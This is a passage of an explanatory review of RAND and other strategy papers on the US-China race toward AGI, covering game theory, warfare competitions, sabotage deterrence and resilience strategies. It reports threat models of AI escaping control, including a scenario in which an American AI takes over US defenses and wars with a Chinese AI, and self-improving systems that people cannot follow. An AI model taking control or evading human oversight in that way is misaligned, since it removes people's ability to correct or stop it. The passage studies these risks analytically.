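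Root's last game adds risks that accumulate over time, including misuse, misalignment and the spread of AGI to others. Root finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. For instance, if the chance of catastrophe is 2 percent each year, the cumulative chance passes 10 percent in the sixth year, which was the level at which restraint became stable in the invented example.

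Cooperation on nonproliferation requires less of the United States and China than mutual restraint does. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 while both were still adding to their arsenals. A similar arrangement for AGI could make a third country less likely to surprise the two powers, but they might keep racing each other.

### Common knowledge and verification

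*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each state. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) similarly suggests that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Both may well be right in a coordination game, but each state can choose only its own restraint, and whether that is rational depends on what it expects the other to do.

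For this reason, Abraham and colleagues think coordination requires common knowledge of the risks. Each government has to know the risks, know that the other knows them, know that the other knows that it knows, and so on. Suppose both governments privately put the danger at 15 percent, but each thinks the other puts it at 5 percent. Each then expects the other to race, as in the first example, and races too. Both would have preferred restraint, and both would probably take the race as proof that the other didn't care about safety.

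Even accurate assessments can't solve this problem if they are secret. If American and Chinese scientists tested the same model together and announced the results jointly, each government would know what the other had seen. Each still might not believe that the other had drawn the same conclusion, especially if Chinese leaders suspected that American warnings were a trick to slow China down.

Abraham and colleagues also want ways to verify that each country is keeping its commitments. They cite nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention as examples of rivals restraining themselves in the face of shared danger. The convention is a discouraging example because it has no formal inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons program after joining it.

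Restraint on AGI might be even harder to check, because the baseline and accelerated strategies differ in how much effort goes into reducing risk. Satellites can photograph a data center, but they can't show how long the engineers inside tested a model. Inspectors with enough access to find out would also be well placed to steal the model. And if there is no clear threshold for AGI, as Mazarr argues, the two sides could disagree in good faith about whether one had broken the agreement.

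Verification doesn't have to be perfect. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, a country should hold back if the probability that its rival will do the same is greater than the gain from racing divided by c. With prizes of 140 and 60 and a 15 percent danger, that threshold is 20 divided by 30, or two-thirds. If the danger were 30 percent, the threshold would fall to one-third. But if AGI were also more decisive, with prizes of 180 and 20, it would return to two-thirds. Governments that expect a decisive advantage therefore need much better inspections to reach the same agreement.

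## RAND's study of AI and four competitions in warfare

In RAND's game-theory models, the modeler chooses the value of reaching AGI first. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, January 2026) is the closest RAND has come to testing whether advanced AI would give a military a decisive edge. Its seven authors include Frelinger and Mueller, who also wrote the AGI rideout strategy. The paper divides warfare into four "building block" competitions: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralized against decentralized command, and cyber offense against cyber defense.

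The study assumes that AI has removed human brainpower as a bottleneck, according to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*. Armed forces then never run short of skilled pilots, analysts or programmers, and are held back only by other limits, such as physics, money or missing information. Assuming such capable AI makes these limits more convincing, because weaker AI couldn't overcome them either.

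Because of the stipulation, the study doesn't have to address whether or when AI will become that capable. It also covers only kinds of fighting that armed forces already know, so an entirely new weapon, such as a shield that stopped every incoming missile, would fall outside the four competitions.

### Quantity against quality

The US military has long preferred a few excellent weapons to many adequate ones, and pays about $80 million for each F-35 fighter. Burdette and colleagues think AI shifts the advantage toward quantity. They base part of their argument on the Lanchester square law, a model of attrition that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester devised around the time of the First World War.

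Under this law, a force's strength is the quality of its weapons multiplied by the square of their number. The number is squared because a force with twice as many aircraft fires twice as many shots and also gives the enemy twice as many targets to destroy. Doubling the accuracy of each aircraft gives only the first benefit.

ScienceBlog reports an example from the study in which 300 autonomous fighters meet 950 cheaper drones, and each fighter is nine times as effective as a drone. The fighters' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000. The drones' strength is 950², or 902,500, so the drones win. The difference in strength is 92,500, and under the law its square root, about 304, is the number of drones that survive. The drones destroy all 300 fighters but lose nearly 650 of their own.

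In the square law, "nine times as effective" means that one fighter shoots down drones nine times as fast as one drone shoots down fighters. Because the drones outnumber the fighters by more than three to one, the fighters begin the battle by destroying only about 2.8 drones for each loss, and the rate gets worse as their numbers fall. ScienceBlog instead describes a fighter that can kill nine enemy aircraft for every one lost. If that were a fixed rate, the fighters would win, losing only about 106 aircraft to destroy all 950 drones.

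The fixed rate is more realistic when aircraft meet in a series of duels, perhaps because each side has trouble finding the other. The square law assumes that all the aircraft fight at once. *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, from the US Army War College's press, explains that Lanchester's equations favor concentrating forces only until there is no more room to move and fire. The equations also assume continuous fire, whereas aircraft carry a few missiles and launch them in bursts, often from different ranges. Small hypothetical changes to the example reverse its result.

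| Case | Strength of the 300 fighters | Strength of the drones | Result under the square law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported example | 810,000 | 902,500 | Drones win, with about 304 left |
| Fighters destroy 100 drones before the rest come within range | 810,000 | 722,500 | Fighters win, with about 99 left |
| Drones arrive in two waves of 475 | 810,000 | 225,625 in each wave | Fighters win, with about 200 left |
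| Each fighter is 11 times as effective | 990,000 | 902,500 | Fighters win, with about 89 left |

Departures from the law can also favor the larger force. A fighter that has fired its last missile is of little use, however good it is, and 950 drones may well carry more missiles in total than the fighters. But 950 is too close to the break-even point of 900 drones for the example to support ScienceBlog's statement that the larger force wins "every time".

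The figure of nine comes from an estimate by RAND's researchers that in 1945 Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, was roughly nine times as lethal as the propeller-driven American P-51D. A threefold advantage in numbers would cancel that out. The researchers suggest that nine to one is probably about the largest advantage any side can achieve against a sophisticated opponent.

The argument depends heavily on that ceiling. If AGI designed a fighter 90 times as effective as a drone, the other side would need about 2,850 drones to match 300 fighters. One pairing of aircraft from 1945 is weak evidence about what superhuman engineers could build. The formula also simplifies the actual air war, in which American pilots learned to attack the jets as they took off and landed.

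The study's cost figures are more persuasive. China's crewed J-20 fighter costs an estimated 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter resembling the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would, according to ScienceBlog. At those prices, 950 drones cost about as much as 202 J-20s, or a third less than 300 J-20s. If both sides spent the same amount, each J-20 would have to be about 22 times as effective as a drone to break even.

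A drone needs no ejection seat or life support, and an air force can store it for years like a missile instead of flying it constantly to train a pilot. In the past, the side that relied on numbers usually had to spend more in total to overcome better weapons, but these savings could let it spend less. The price gap may be smaller in the 300-fighter example because those fighters are also autonomous and would bring the same savings.

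### Hiding against finding

Burdette and colleagues think AI could help armies hide as much as it helps their enemies find them. AI can combine satellite images, radar and intercepted signals faster than human analysts, which could make armies easier to find. But the researchers also imagine "fog of war machines", software that would direct decoys, send fake radio traffic and move real units while no satellite was overhead. The software might also reveal some real forces on purpose, so that the enemy learned to distrust its own sensors.

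Past successes in military deception were haphazard and often depended on a few talented amateurs. In Operation Mincemeat in 1943, for example, British intelligence put false invasion plans on a corpse and let it wash ashore in Spain, where German agents obtained copies. AI could plan deceptions continuously and calculate which mix of decoys and movements would cause the most confusion for the money.

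ScienceBlog reports two reasons why more intelligence might not solve the finder's problem. The first is that combining reports from many sensors into one accurate picture is NP-hard, which means that nobody has found a method that solves every large case quickly. This is the weaker reason, because a commander could often manage with a good approximation. The stronger reason is that even a superintelligent system can't analyze information it doesn't have. If a tank and a decoy look the same to every sensor in range, the system can't tell them apart by intelligence alone. Edward Geist, who co-wrote the study, had worked on the same question in *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), according to RAND's list of his publications.

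In a hypothetical case, a country hides 100 missile launchers among 900 decoys, and the attacker's AI identifies 90 percent of each correctly. It therefore marks 90 launchers and 90 decoys as real. If no missile misses, the attacker destroys 90 launchers with 180 missiles, instead of the 1,000 needed to hit everything. That would be a superb result in a conventional war, but if the launchers carry nuclear weapons, the strike has failed because ten of them survive.

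RAND's interest in deception is older than the current concern with AGI. Its researchers proposed deception as a leading military use of AI in *Military Deception* (2019), a commentary in War on the Rocks. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes Chinese troops learning to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed false data to enemy systems. The troops also practice noticing when their own AI is wrong. This training shows that Chinese commanders expect deception to work, though only a war would show whether it works against the best American systems.

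### Centralized against decentralized command

Burdette and colleagues favor mission command, an existing practice in which senior leaders set the objective and local units decide how to achieve it. If AI could plan better than any general, a military might instead let one system at headquarters direct everything, or let each swarm of drones decide for itself, but the researchers expect neither extreme to prevail.

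RAND's researchers think the main obstacle to central control is a lack of information, which smarter AI wouldn't supply. A unit at the front may know that a bridge is down, while headquarters knows that reinforcements are coming from another direction. AI could help both make better decisions, but each would still know things the other didn't. The argument is strongest when the enemy is jamming communications. If every unit could instantly send headquarters everything it saw, there would be much less reason to delegate.

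James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, goes much further in *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). He argues that in a war between AGI-enabled militaries, the side that slows down to let people intervene will lose. Human officers would write their intent before the war, in a document perhaps tens of thousands of pages long, and AI agents would carry it out. If a swarm of 10,000 drones lost 1,000 while attacking one of its ten targets, an agent traveling with it could reassign some of the remaining drones. A higher-level agent could send drones from elsewhere if the whole swarm was failing.

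Lacey's system is still mission command, but with software in place of local commanders, so he and RAND disagree more about the role of people than about structure. His version also makes mistakes in the original order far more dangerous. A captain can question an order that no longer makes sense, but Lacey expects the decisive battles to end before anyone has learned from experience.

### Cyber offense against cyber defense

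Attackers have the advantage in cyberspace today because they need only one flaw among millions of lines of code, while defenders have to protect everything. Burdette and colleagues think AI could begin to reverse this if it helps programmers write software with far fewer flaws, because even a brilliant attacker would then have less to exploit.

RAND's New '90s scenario assumes that AGI favors attackers, whereas the warfare study gives a reason to expect it to favor defenders. Both could be true at different times. An attacker can use a new AI system against old software right away, but a military may need years to replace the code in its ships, aircraft and power supplies. Even if AI eventually favors defenders, the first state with a much better system could find its rival unusually vulnerable for a while.

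Defensive AI also creates new targets. According to ScienceBlog, the authors warn that an enemy who takes over an AI security monitor could gain access to the whole network it protects.

A splendid first cyber strike, Mitre's example of a wonder weapon, would be harder than an ordinary attack because it would have to disable every network the victim could use to strike back. If there were 20 such networks and the attacker had a 95 percent chance of disabling each one, the chance of disabling all 20 would be only about 36 percent, assuming the networks fail independently. If they all ran the same software, a single flaw might be enough to disable them all, so using different systems could protect a country as much as removing flaws does.

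### Implications for a wonder weapon

All four findings suggest that superior intelligence alone would not be decisive. The advantage might go to the side that best carries out the transition, which fits Horowitz's work on adopting military technology. The study recommends that the US military use AI for "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". ScienceBlog adds that the Pentagon would have to accept losing drones and resist loading each one with expensive features.

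The findings apply best to a contest between two countries that both have very good AI. The 950 drones in the Lanchester example are autonomous, so their owner needs advanced AI as well. If only one state had AGI, it might build both the better fighters and the larger fleet. But it would still have to manufacture them, and a rival could see the factories and respond. China, which already makes most of the world's small commercial drones, would be well placed to compete on numbers.

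An attacker could also combine advantages that each look modest. In the Lanchester example, a cyberattack that grounded 51 of the 950 drones before the battle would be enough for the 300 fighters to win. Small advantages in finding targets and protecting communications could add to the effect. The study's findings therefore make a wonder weapon seem less likely in familiar kinds of warfare, but they don't rule one out.

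### A revolution in military affairs?

Defense analysts use the term "revolution in military affairs" for a change so large that it makes older ways of fighting obsolete. *The AI "Revolution in Military Affairs"* (Daniels, 2022) traces the idea to Soviet writers of the 1980s, who feared that American sensors and precision weapons would cancel out the Soviet advantage in troops. Andrew Marshall, who directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, adapted the idea to study how new technologies affect war.

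Daniels, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), judged AI by four components of such a revolution. The technology has to change, and armed forces have to build it into their weapons, develop new ways to fight with them, and reorganize around those methods. Germany's blitzkrieg, for instance, needed tanks, fast-moving operations, and separate tank units that didn't wait for infantry.

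In December 2022, Daniels concluded that AI was unlikely to reshape military affairs in the near term. The technology was advancing quickly but unevenly, and it often failed in conditions it had not been trained on. Neither the United States nor China had reorganized its forces around AI. He published this three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and his description of the technology is now out of date.

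In the 2026 war on Iran, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets, using AI to combine intelligence, rank targets and plan strikes, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). Lacey says the campaign lasted 38 days, which works out to more than 340 targets a day. He credits the military's Smart Maven system with making targeting five times as fast, and Anthropic's Claude with a further tenfold increase.

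Arquilla (2026) argues in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that speed didn't settle the war and that strategic air power failed yet again, even with AI's help. The case is a useful warning against measuring victory by the number of targets. It can't refute claims about AGI, because the AI in the campaign was well short of what RAND stipulates.

Daniels's point about organization has held up better than his forecast. Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (August 2026) uses autonomous drones as a case study and identifies eight bottlenecks to the rapid AI transformation the Pentagon wants. Drones are the kind of cheap, numerous weapon that RAND favors in its study, so slow adoption could deprive the United States of much of the advantage it might get from having the best AI.

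Ben Zweibelson thinks this way of reasoning is out of date. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University Press in February, Zweibelson (2026) predicts an "immediate and total disruption" of strategic thought and war within a decade. He borrows Aschenbrenner's comparison of today's AI to the atomic bomb and AGI to the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. He argues that once an AI system can write an original doctoral dissertation, a thousand copies of it can write a thousand dissertations, and the system can use the results to improve itself. People would soon be unable to follow what it was doing.

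Zweibelson disagrees with Daniels and RAND partly because they are forecasting different things. Daniels was assessing the AI of 2022, while Zweibelson defines AGI as an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities, which in most of the RAND papers would count as superintelligence. His objection to any study built from familiar competitions is fair, since a system that found a new way to fight wouldn't have to win the old ones. But writing a million dissertations would not build a factory or reveal what is under a camouflage net, and his argument needs an explanation of how the system would get past such limits.

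His own scenario also gives little support to the idea that the first state with AGI would prevail. An American company announces AGI in late 2026, and China follows in 2027, partly through theft. By 2030, the American system has made incoming missiles harmless, which would count as a wonder weapon. When the American system takes control of US defenses that May, the Chinese system treats this as a threat and responds within 12 hours. The two systems destroy each other in what Zweibelson calls a "phantasmal war", too fast and too strange for people to follow. Almost all advanced technology stops working, and survivors on both sides return to something like seventeenth-century conditions, unsure who won.

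## RAND strategies that do not depend on reaching AGI first

RAND's study of warfare suggests that better AI wouldn't win a war by itself. If so, the United States might be safe without reaching AGI first. Several RAND authors have proposed alternatives to racing for it. They write in their own names, mostly in a series called "expert insights", and their proposals don't form a single RAND strategy.

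Some of RAND's strategies respond to an outside plan. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed that rival states threaten sabotage to keep one another from dominating AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplies training data.

### Deterrence by sabotage

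Hendrycks and his coauthors call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If American spies learned that China was close to superintelligence, the United States would have reason to disable the project. China could lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and perhaps dominate the United States as completely as the conquistadors dominated the Aztecs. The United States might secretly corrupt a training run or, if that failed, attack the data center. China would have the same reasons to disable an American project. If each government expects this of the other, neither should try to get superintelligence alone.

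The plan relies mainly on the threat of sabotage, but it also includes continued investment and limits on the spread of advanced chips, so that nobody else gets far ahead. Hendrycks and his coauthors accept the strong form of the decisiveness assumption. Their plan requires the United States to stop anyone else from winning the race to AGI alone, even if it doesn't win itself.

For the threat to deter China, Chinese leaders have to believe that the United States would notice their project in time, decide to act, and do enough damage. If each step hypothetically had a 60 percent chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, all three would succeed about 22 percent of the time, and a government that expected lasting dominance might well accept that risk. If each step had a 90 percent chance, all three would succeed 73 percent of the time.

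RAND published a reply, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), the same month. Besides the unreliable intelligence and the missing threshold, Mazarr later raised two practical objections. The first was that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The second was that a state that reached superintelligence before the attack could probably block it, so the threat might encourage a government to hurry. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr worried most that two governments watching each other this closely, without knowing what they were looking for, would end up with a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

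The objection about targets is strong against missiles but weaker against covert sabotage, since an agent who corrupts one training run doesn't have to hit hundreds of sites. But covert sabotage has a different weakness as a deterrent, because a government has to show that it can get inside its rival's computers to make the threat believable, and the rival can then find and close the opening.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers. They argue that intelligence agencies already spy on rival AI projects and military hackers already prepare to disrupt them, because that is their job even when little is at stake. Chinese analysts presumably understand the importance of AI as well as American ones. Rehman and his coauthors had called the threat "unilateral and coercive", and Hendrycks and Khoja respond that this mistakes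 self-defense for aggression.

They are probably right that both countries will prepare for sabotage whatever their official doctrine. But preparing the tools is different from promising to use them, and RAND's authors object mainly to the promise. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that a rival's progress is harder to monitor reliably than Hendrycks and his coauthors acknowledge.

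The threat of sabotage that Hendrycks and his coauthors propose is least reliable in the case they most want to prevent, a sudden breakthrough that gives the first mover a lasting advantage. Rivals would have little time to detect the project and respond. Because the advantage would last, the leading state would also be willing to run a much larger risk of sabotage.

### Restraint, reassurance and resilience

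Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because each superpower had a secure second strike and could safely wait. MAIM requires both governments to stand ready to strike first.

Under his alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would each formally commit not to attack the other's AI programs. They could also cooperate against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon. Both would need better intelligence about what the other was building. The United States would keep investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind. Most important, it would make its society less vulnerable to attack. It could hide, spread out and defend its data centers, greatly improve computer security, and practice running essential services when some systems have failed. It would also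 keep several ways to retaliate, so that no attacker could expect an AI-enabled strike to go unpunished.

The theory is that a government won't start a preventive war if it can see what its rival is doing, keep up, and recover from an attack. Whether this holds depends on how superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects it to come in a thousand small steps over a fairly long period, with much faster progress in some fields than in others. Even a brilliant system would have to wait for scientists to validate its discoveries and for factories to make its products. He says most reports on official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which adoption matters as much as how powerful the models are. If so, neither government currently has a strong motive to attack.

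Two parts of the proposal conflict. Hiding data centers protects them, but it also makes it harder for the rival to know what is going on inside the country, and good intelligence is meant to reassure each side. The superpowers partly solved this problem with submarines, since each could count the other's in port but lose track of them at sea. The number of submarines was a reasonable guide to how much damage they could do, but the number of data centers is a much poorer guide to what the models inside them can do.

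Mazarr concedes that the calm could end if "a single, profound threshold" forced one side to face the possibility of strategic defeat. A promise not to attack is easy to break, so it would be least reliable at that moment. Resilience would still help, because it doesn't depend on anyone's good faith. But if the leader's advantage grew faster than the other side could repair its defenses, resilience would only delay the defeat.

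### The AGI Rideout strategy

In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it before retaliating, instead of launching missiles on the first warning. A country has that choice only if its weapons can survive the attack. In the 1950s, Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues at RAND warned that a surprise attack could destroy American bombers on their overseas bases. The superpowers eventually put many of their weapons in submarines and reinforced silos, so a leader who received a radar warning could wait to find out whether it was true.

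Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy, published in April 2026, is inspired by the developments that stabilized this rivalry. It is meant to get the United States through the transition to AGI without a disaster, whichever country is ahead and however long the transition takes. Mueller had also helped write the reply to MAIM.

One part of the strategy is to protect the AI ecosystem, including the data centers, companies and people that American progress depends on. Suppose ten data centers hold all the computing power American developers need. An enemy who destroys eight would nearly stop their work. If the same chips are spread evenly over 40 sites, destroying eight removes only a fifth of the computing power. Spreading them out gives the enemy less to gain from attacking and the president less reason to respond in panic.

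*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blogger's review of the strategy, lists hardening, dispersal, backup capacity and protection for key personnel among the measures. It also reports that Frelinger and Mueller reject preventive attacks on AI infrastructure because such attacks could start a catastrophic war.

The other part of the strategy is being able to counter new AI-enabled weapons quickly. Suppose a rival needs ten months to develop and field one. If the United States notices after three months and takes another 12 to build a countermeasure, it is exposed for five months. If it notices after one month and needs only eight more, the countermeasure is ready a month before the weapon. According to *Analytical Evaluation Report*, Frelinger and Mueller want two new bodies to speed this up: a National Intelligence Center for AI to watch for threatening military uses, and a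 Strategic AI Response Agency to develop countermeasures. The Pentagon's existing Strategic Capabilities Office would have a coordinating role.

Neither part requires American companies to speed up or slow down. If the country can survive a period in second place, it has less reason to cut corners to stay in first. Because companies don't have to slow down, the United States doesn't need a treaty with China or inspectors to enforce one. Frelinger and Mueller want to avoid disrupting American progress, and protecting data centers from sabotage helps it continue. They want future leaders to have as many options as possible in a world with advanced AI.

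One argument against relying on a sprint to AGI is that many things have to go right. *Analytical Evaluation Report* lists five conditions for a sprint to work: the United States gets to AGI first, the benefits come quickly, no rival attacks beforehand, the advantage lasts, and society copes with the disruption. If each had an independent 80 percent chance, all five would hold only about a third of the time. They aren't independent, since a breakthrough large enough to bring quick benefits might also produce a lasting lead. But a government that relies on a sprint still needs a plan in case one of the conditions fails.

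The review fairly questions how Rideout can depend on spotting dangerous uses of AI early if, as MAIM's critics say, a government can't tell when a rival is nearing AGI. Spotting dangerous uses is sometimes easier. A new missile, for example, needs tests and factories, which satellites can photograph. But a new cyber weapon may leave no trace until someone uses it, so early warning would be weakest against cyberattacks, where AI can act fastest.

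*Analytical Evaluation Report* also points out that China could misread hardened data centers as a sign that Washington was preparing for a confrontation. A similar worry led the United States and the Soviet Union to limit missile defenses by treaty in 1972, because a country with a good enough shield might feel safe striking first. Dispersing data centers seems fairly harmless by comparison, but countermeasures that could neutralize most of China's forces would alarm Beijing even if the United States called them defensive.

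Frelinger and Mueller describe the strategy as relatively cheap, which the reviewer doubts. Spreading chips across many sites makes it harder to train one large model, because the chips have to exchange data over longer distances. Leaving the pace of AI development alone also has a drawback, because resilience could limit the damage from an accident but wouldn't stop an American company from skipping safety tests to beat a domestic competitor.

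Self-improving AI is the most serious threat to Rideout. If AGI cut the rival's development time from ten months to two, even the faster American response would leave the United States exposed for seven months, and the rival could use that time to prepare the next weapon. American AI might speed up the countermeasures too, but only if it was nearly as good as the rival's. Rideout therefore makes being first less necessary, but the United States would still have to stay close. The nuclear analogy is weakest here, because a missile in a silo doesn't become obsolete in a few months.

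### The diffusion marathon

Resilience helps a country survive coming second, but RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, offers a way to come out ahead. Ding thinks the United States is "training for the wrong" race. He expects a marathon, in which countries compete over many years to spread AI through their economies, while national security circles imagine a sprint that ends within a few years, when one country introduces AGI. Most of the paper is about how the United States could run the marathon.

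Suppose country A has the best AI in the world, which raises its users' output by 30 percent, but only a tenth of its economy uses it. Country B's AI raises output by 20 percent, and two-fifths of its economy uses it. Country A's total output rises by 3 percent and country B's by 8 percent. To match country B without wider adoption, country A would need AI that raised its users' output by 80 percent. Training more workers and connecting more firms might be a much easier way to close the gap.

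It isn't obvious whether the United States or China would win a long competition to adopt AI. *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding's 2023 Senate testimony, argued that China looks like a science and technology superpower if judged by its inventions, but is far from being one if judged by its capacity to spread new technology. In RAND's 2023 scenarios, however, experts thought China might do better than the United States at using existing AI. Since then, China has adopted an "AI+" policy with goals for using AI broadly across its economy. If that policy works, China might do better in a long competition than Ding's testimony suggests.

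In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's top policy official from 2021 to 2023, and Jim Mitre count at least five races between the United States and China. The countries compete to develop the best AI, to use it in their armed forces and intelligence agencies, to use it in their economies, and to supply it to the rest of the world. They also have to avoid a race to the bottom on safety.

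Other RAND work calls this a pentathlon, but unlike in a real pentathlon, nobody knows how many points each of the five races is worth. If AGI were worth far more than the other four combined, a country could win that race, lose the rest and still come first overall.

The diffusion marathon strategy fails if AGI removes the obstacles that make diffusion slow. An AI system that could study a company for a week and then do most of its office work would require far less retraining and reorganizing. The first country to have it could also be the first to adopt it widely. If that country kept the system from everyone else, its rivals' trained workers and modern networks would be much less useful. Without such a breakthrough, better adoption is useful even if AGI is decades away, which makes this one of the less risky strategies in RAND's collection.

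### Losing the sprint and winning later

Widespread use of AI also creates more places for it to fail, which *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) treats as a source of national advantage. Jackson starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that serious failures are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to correct mistakes. Power grids and financial markets were already like this, and companies are now adding AI agents that act quickly and sometimes unpredictably. A 2026 Deloitte survey found that only one in five firms already using AI had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

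In Jackson's account, reaching AGI first brings benefits gradually, along with losses from accidents, misuse and social disruption. A country's gain depends on the difference between the two over time, so one that gets AGI later but handles the losses better could gain more overall.

The paper describes four futures. In all of them AI brings large benefits, but the losses range from small to nearly catastrophic. A chart shows the runner-up in the race to AGI overtaking the winner in the two middle futures, even though its losses are only 5 percent lower. The chart has no figures, but invented ones can reproduce it. Suppose AGI brings each country gains of 100 a year. The winner has it for ten years, while the runner-up gets it two years later and has annual losses 5 percent lower.

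| Future | Winner's losses per year | Winner's total after ten years | Runner-up's total after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant net benefit | 20 | 800 | 648 |
| Small net benefit | 90 | 100 | 116 |
| Small net cost | 102 | −20 | 25 |
| Significant net cost | 200 | −1,000 | −720 |

When losses are 90 a year, the winner keeps 10 a year and the runner-up keeps 14.5, so the runner-up, despite starting two years later, passes the winner about six and a half years after the winner's start. When losses are 102 a year, the same small advantage means that the runner-up gains 2.5 a year while the winner loses 2.

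The result depends heavily on gains and losses being close in size. When losses are only 20 a year, the runner-up keeps 81 a year to the winner's 80 and needs 162 years to catch up. Jackson acknowledges that resilience matters less in such a mild future. In the worst future, the runner-up does less badly in the table partly because it started later. But he expects the damage in that future to spread across borders, so even a country that never adopted AI could suffer badly.

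The precautions also cost money. In the future with a small net benefit, they save the runner-up 4.5 a year. If they cost 3 a year, the runner-up's ten-year total drops to 92 and it is still behind.

Jackson thinks the winner of the race to AGI would also be in debt, since American investment in advanced AI already runs to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. That debt would help a country that stayed out of the race and adopted the technology later, but not necessarily the runner-up, which may have borrowed just as much.

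A short monopoly could reverse the result. If the winner gained 150 a year instead of 100 while nobody else had AGI, its ten-year total in the same future would rise from 100 to 200, and the runner-up wouldn't pass it until the 29th year.

Growth matters even more. Suppose the gains grow by 5 percent a year because AI helps improve itself, and the runner-up follows the same path two years behind. If the losses stay constant, the winner has 358 after ten years and the runner-up has 271. The winner's lead then widens every year, though the runner-up is never more than two years behind in technology. But if the losses also grow by 5 percent a year, the runner-up is ahead after ten years, by 138 to 126. So Jackson's case depends on whether more powerful AI does more damage as well as more good. Governments could start collecting useful evidence now by tracking how often AI accidents happen, and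 how much damage they do, as models improve.

None of this arithmetic would apply if the winner could use its lead to keep the runner-up from getting AGI at all. Jackson plausibly expects other countries to have strong incentives to break such a monopoly, but they might not succeed.

For futures where the race stays open, he borrows from Cold War civil defense and the terrorism preparations after September 11. He compares AI incidents to fires, which a country can contain with firebreaks and put out early if it has the equipment. Local governments, power companies and ordinary firms could do some of this without waiting for the federal government. He finds that the national AI strategies of the United States and China both include measures against risk, but neither presents managing risk well as a way to gain on a rival.

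### Archetypes and common ground

*Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six archetypal strategies, each built around a different national goal. Mazarr and Agachi argue that the July 2025 AI Action Plan, which lists short- and medium-term steps to keep America's lead, isn't a comprehensive strategy. They also expect AI to sort countries into winners and losers more slowly than some enthusiasts claim. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the AI Era*, a ChatGPT-written summary from Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, describes the six strategies.

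| Main goal | How it would succeed | What could make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Technology leadership | The United States keeps the best models and chips | Open models spread the technology, or China's state funding outlasts private investors |
| Domestic diffusion | Every sector adopts AI | Job losses, hesitant agencies or safety failures slow adoption |
| Global network predominance | Other countries rely on American chips, cloud services and data centers | China subsidizes alternatives, or countries insist on their own systems |
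| Domestic safety and alignment | People trust American models and adopt them widely | Rules slow innovation while other countries ignore them |
| Benefits for Americans | Better jobs and health care keep public support | Inequality and distrust grow |
| Benefits for the world | Help with health, education and development wins goodwill | China offers better partnerships, or the US budget is too small |

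A government could pursue several of these strategies at once, and the summary presents them as complementary. Which goal is the main one still matters when they conflict or compete for money. For example, strict licensing of new models would serve safety but slow diffusion.

Only technology leadership relies much on being ahead, and a sudden and lasting Chinese lead would directly defeat that strategy. Such a lead would hurt the other strategies to varying degrees. Countries whose hospitals and banks ran on American AI systems might switch to a far better Chinese one, though probably over years. Americans would still benefit from AI that cured diseases, even if China had something better. Safety work would prevent some accidents at home but wouldn't protect the country from a hostile state with overwhelming power.

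Mazarr and Agachi end with several no-regret steps that could begin before anyone settles on a strategy. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence* extended this idea in September 2026. According to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), the paper's main recommendation is "Freedom of Action", which means spending money now to keep many options open. The money would go toward AI safety, better knowledge of what developers at home and abroad are doing, technology for verifying agreements, and emergency plans.

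The seven archetypes in this newer paper cover a much wider range. In one, the United States and China build superintelligence together under shared control. Another imposes a worldwide moratorium on development above a set level. A third, which Clark thinks is closest to current American policy, relies on markets and competition to make AI safe. A fourth prepares scattered, self-sufficient settlements so that some people survive if everything else fails. In a fifth, called deterrence, the United States would halt its own most advanced work and, if necessary, destroy foreign programs. Deterrence goes further than MAIM, and the RAND authors' doubts about targets and intelligence would apply to it even more strongly.

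Whether one country can gain a decisive advantage is one of the paper's five main uncertainties, so RAND can make recommendations without settling the question. But options can expire, and if officials wait for proof that a decisive advantage is possible, a rival may already have one by then. A government that wants to keep its freedom of action therefore needs to decide beforehand what evidence would make it commit.

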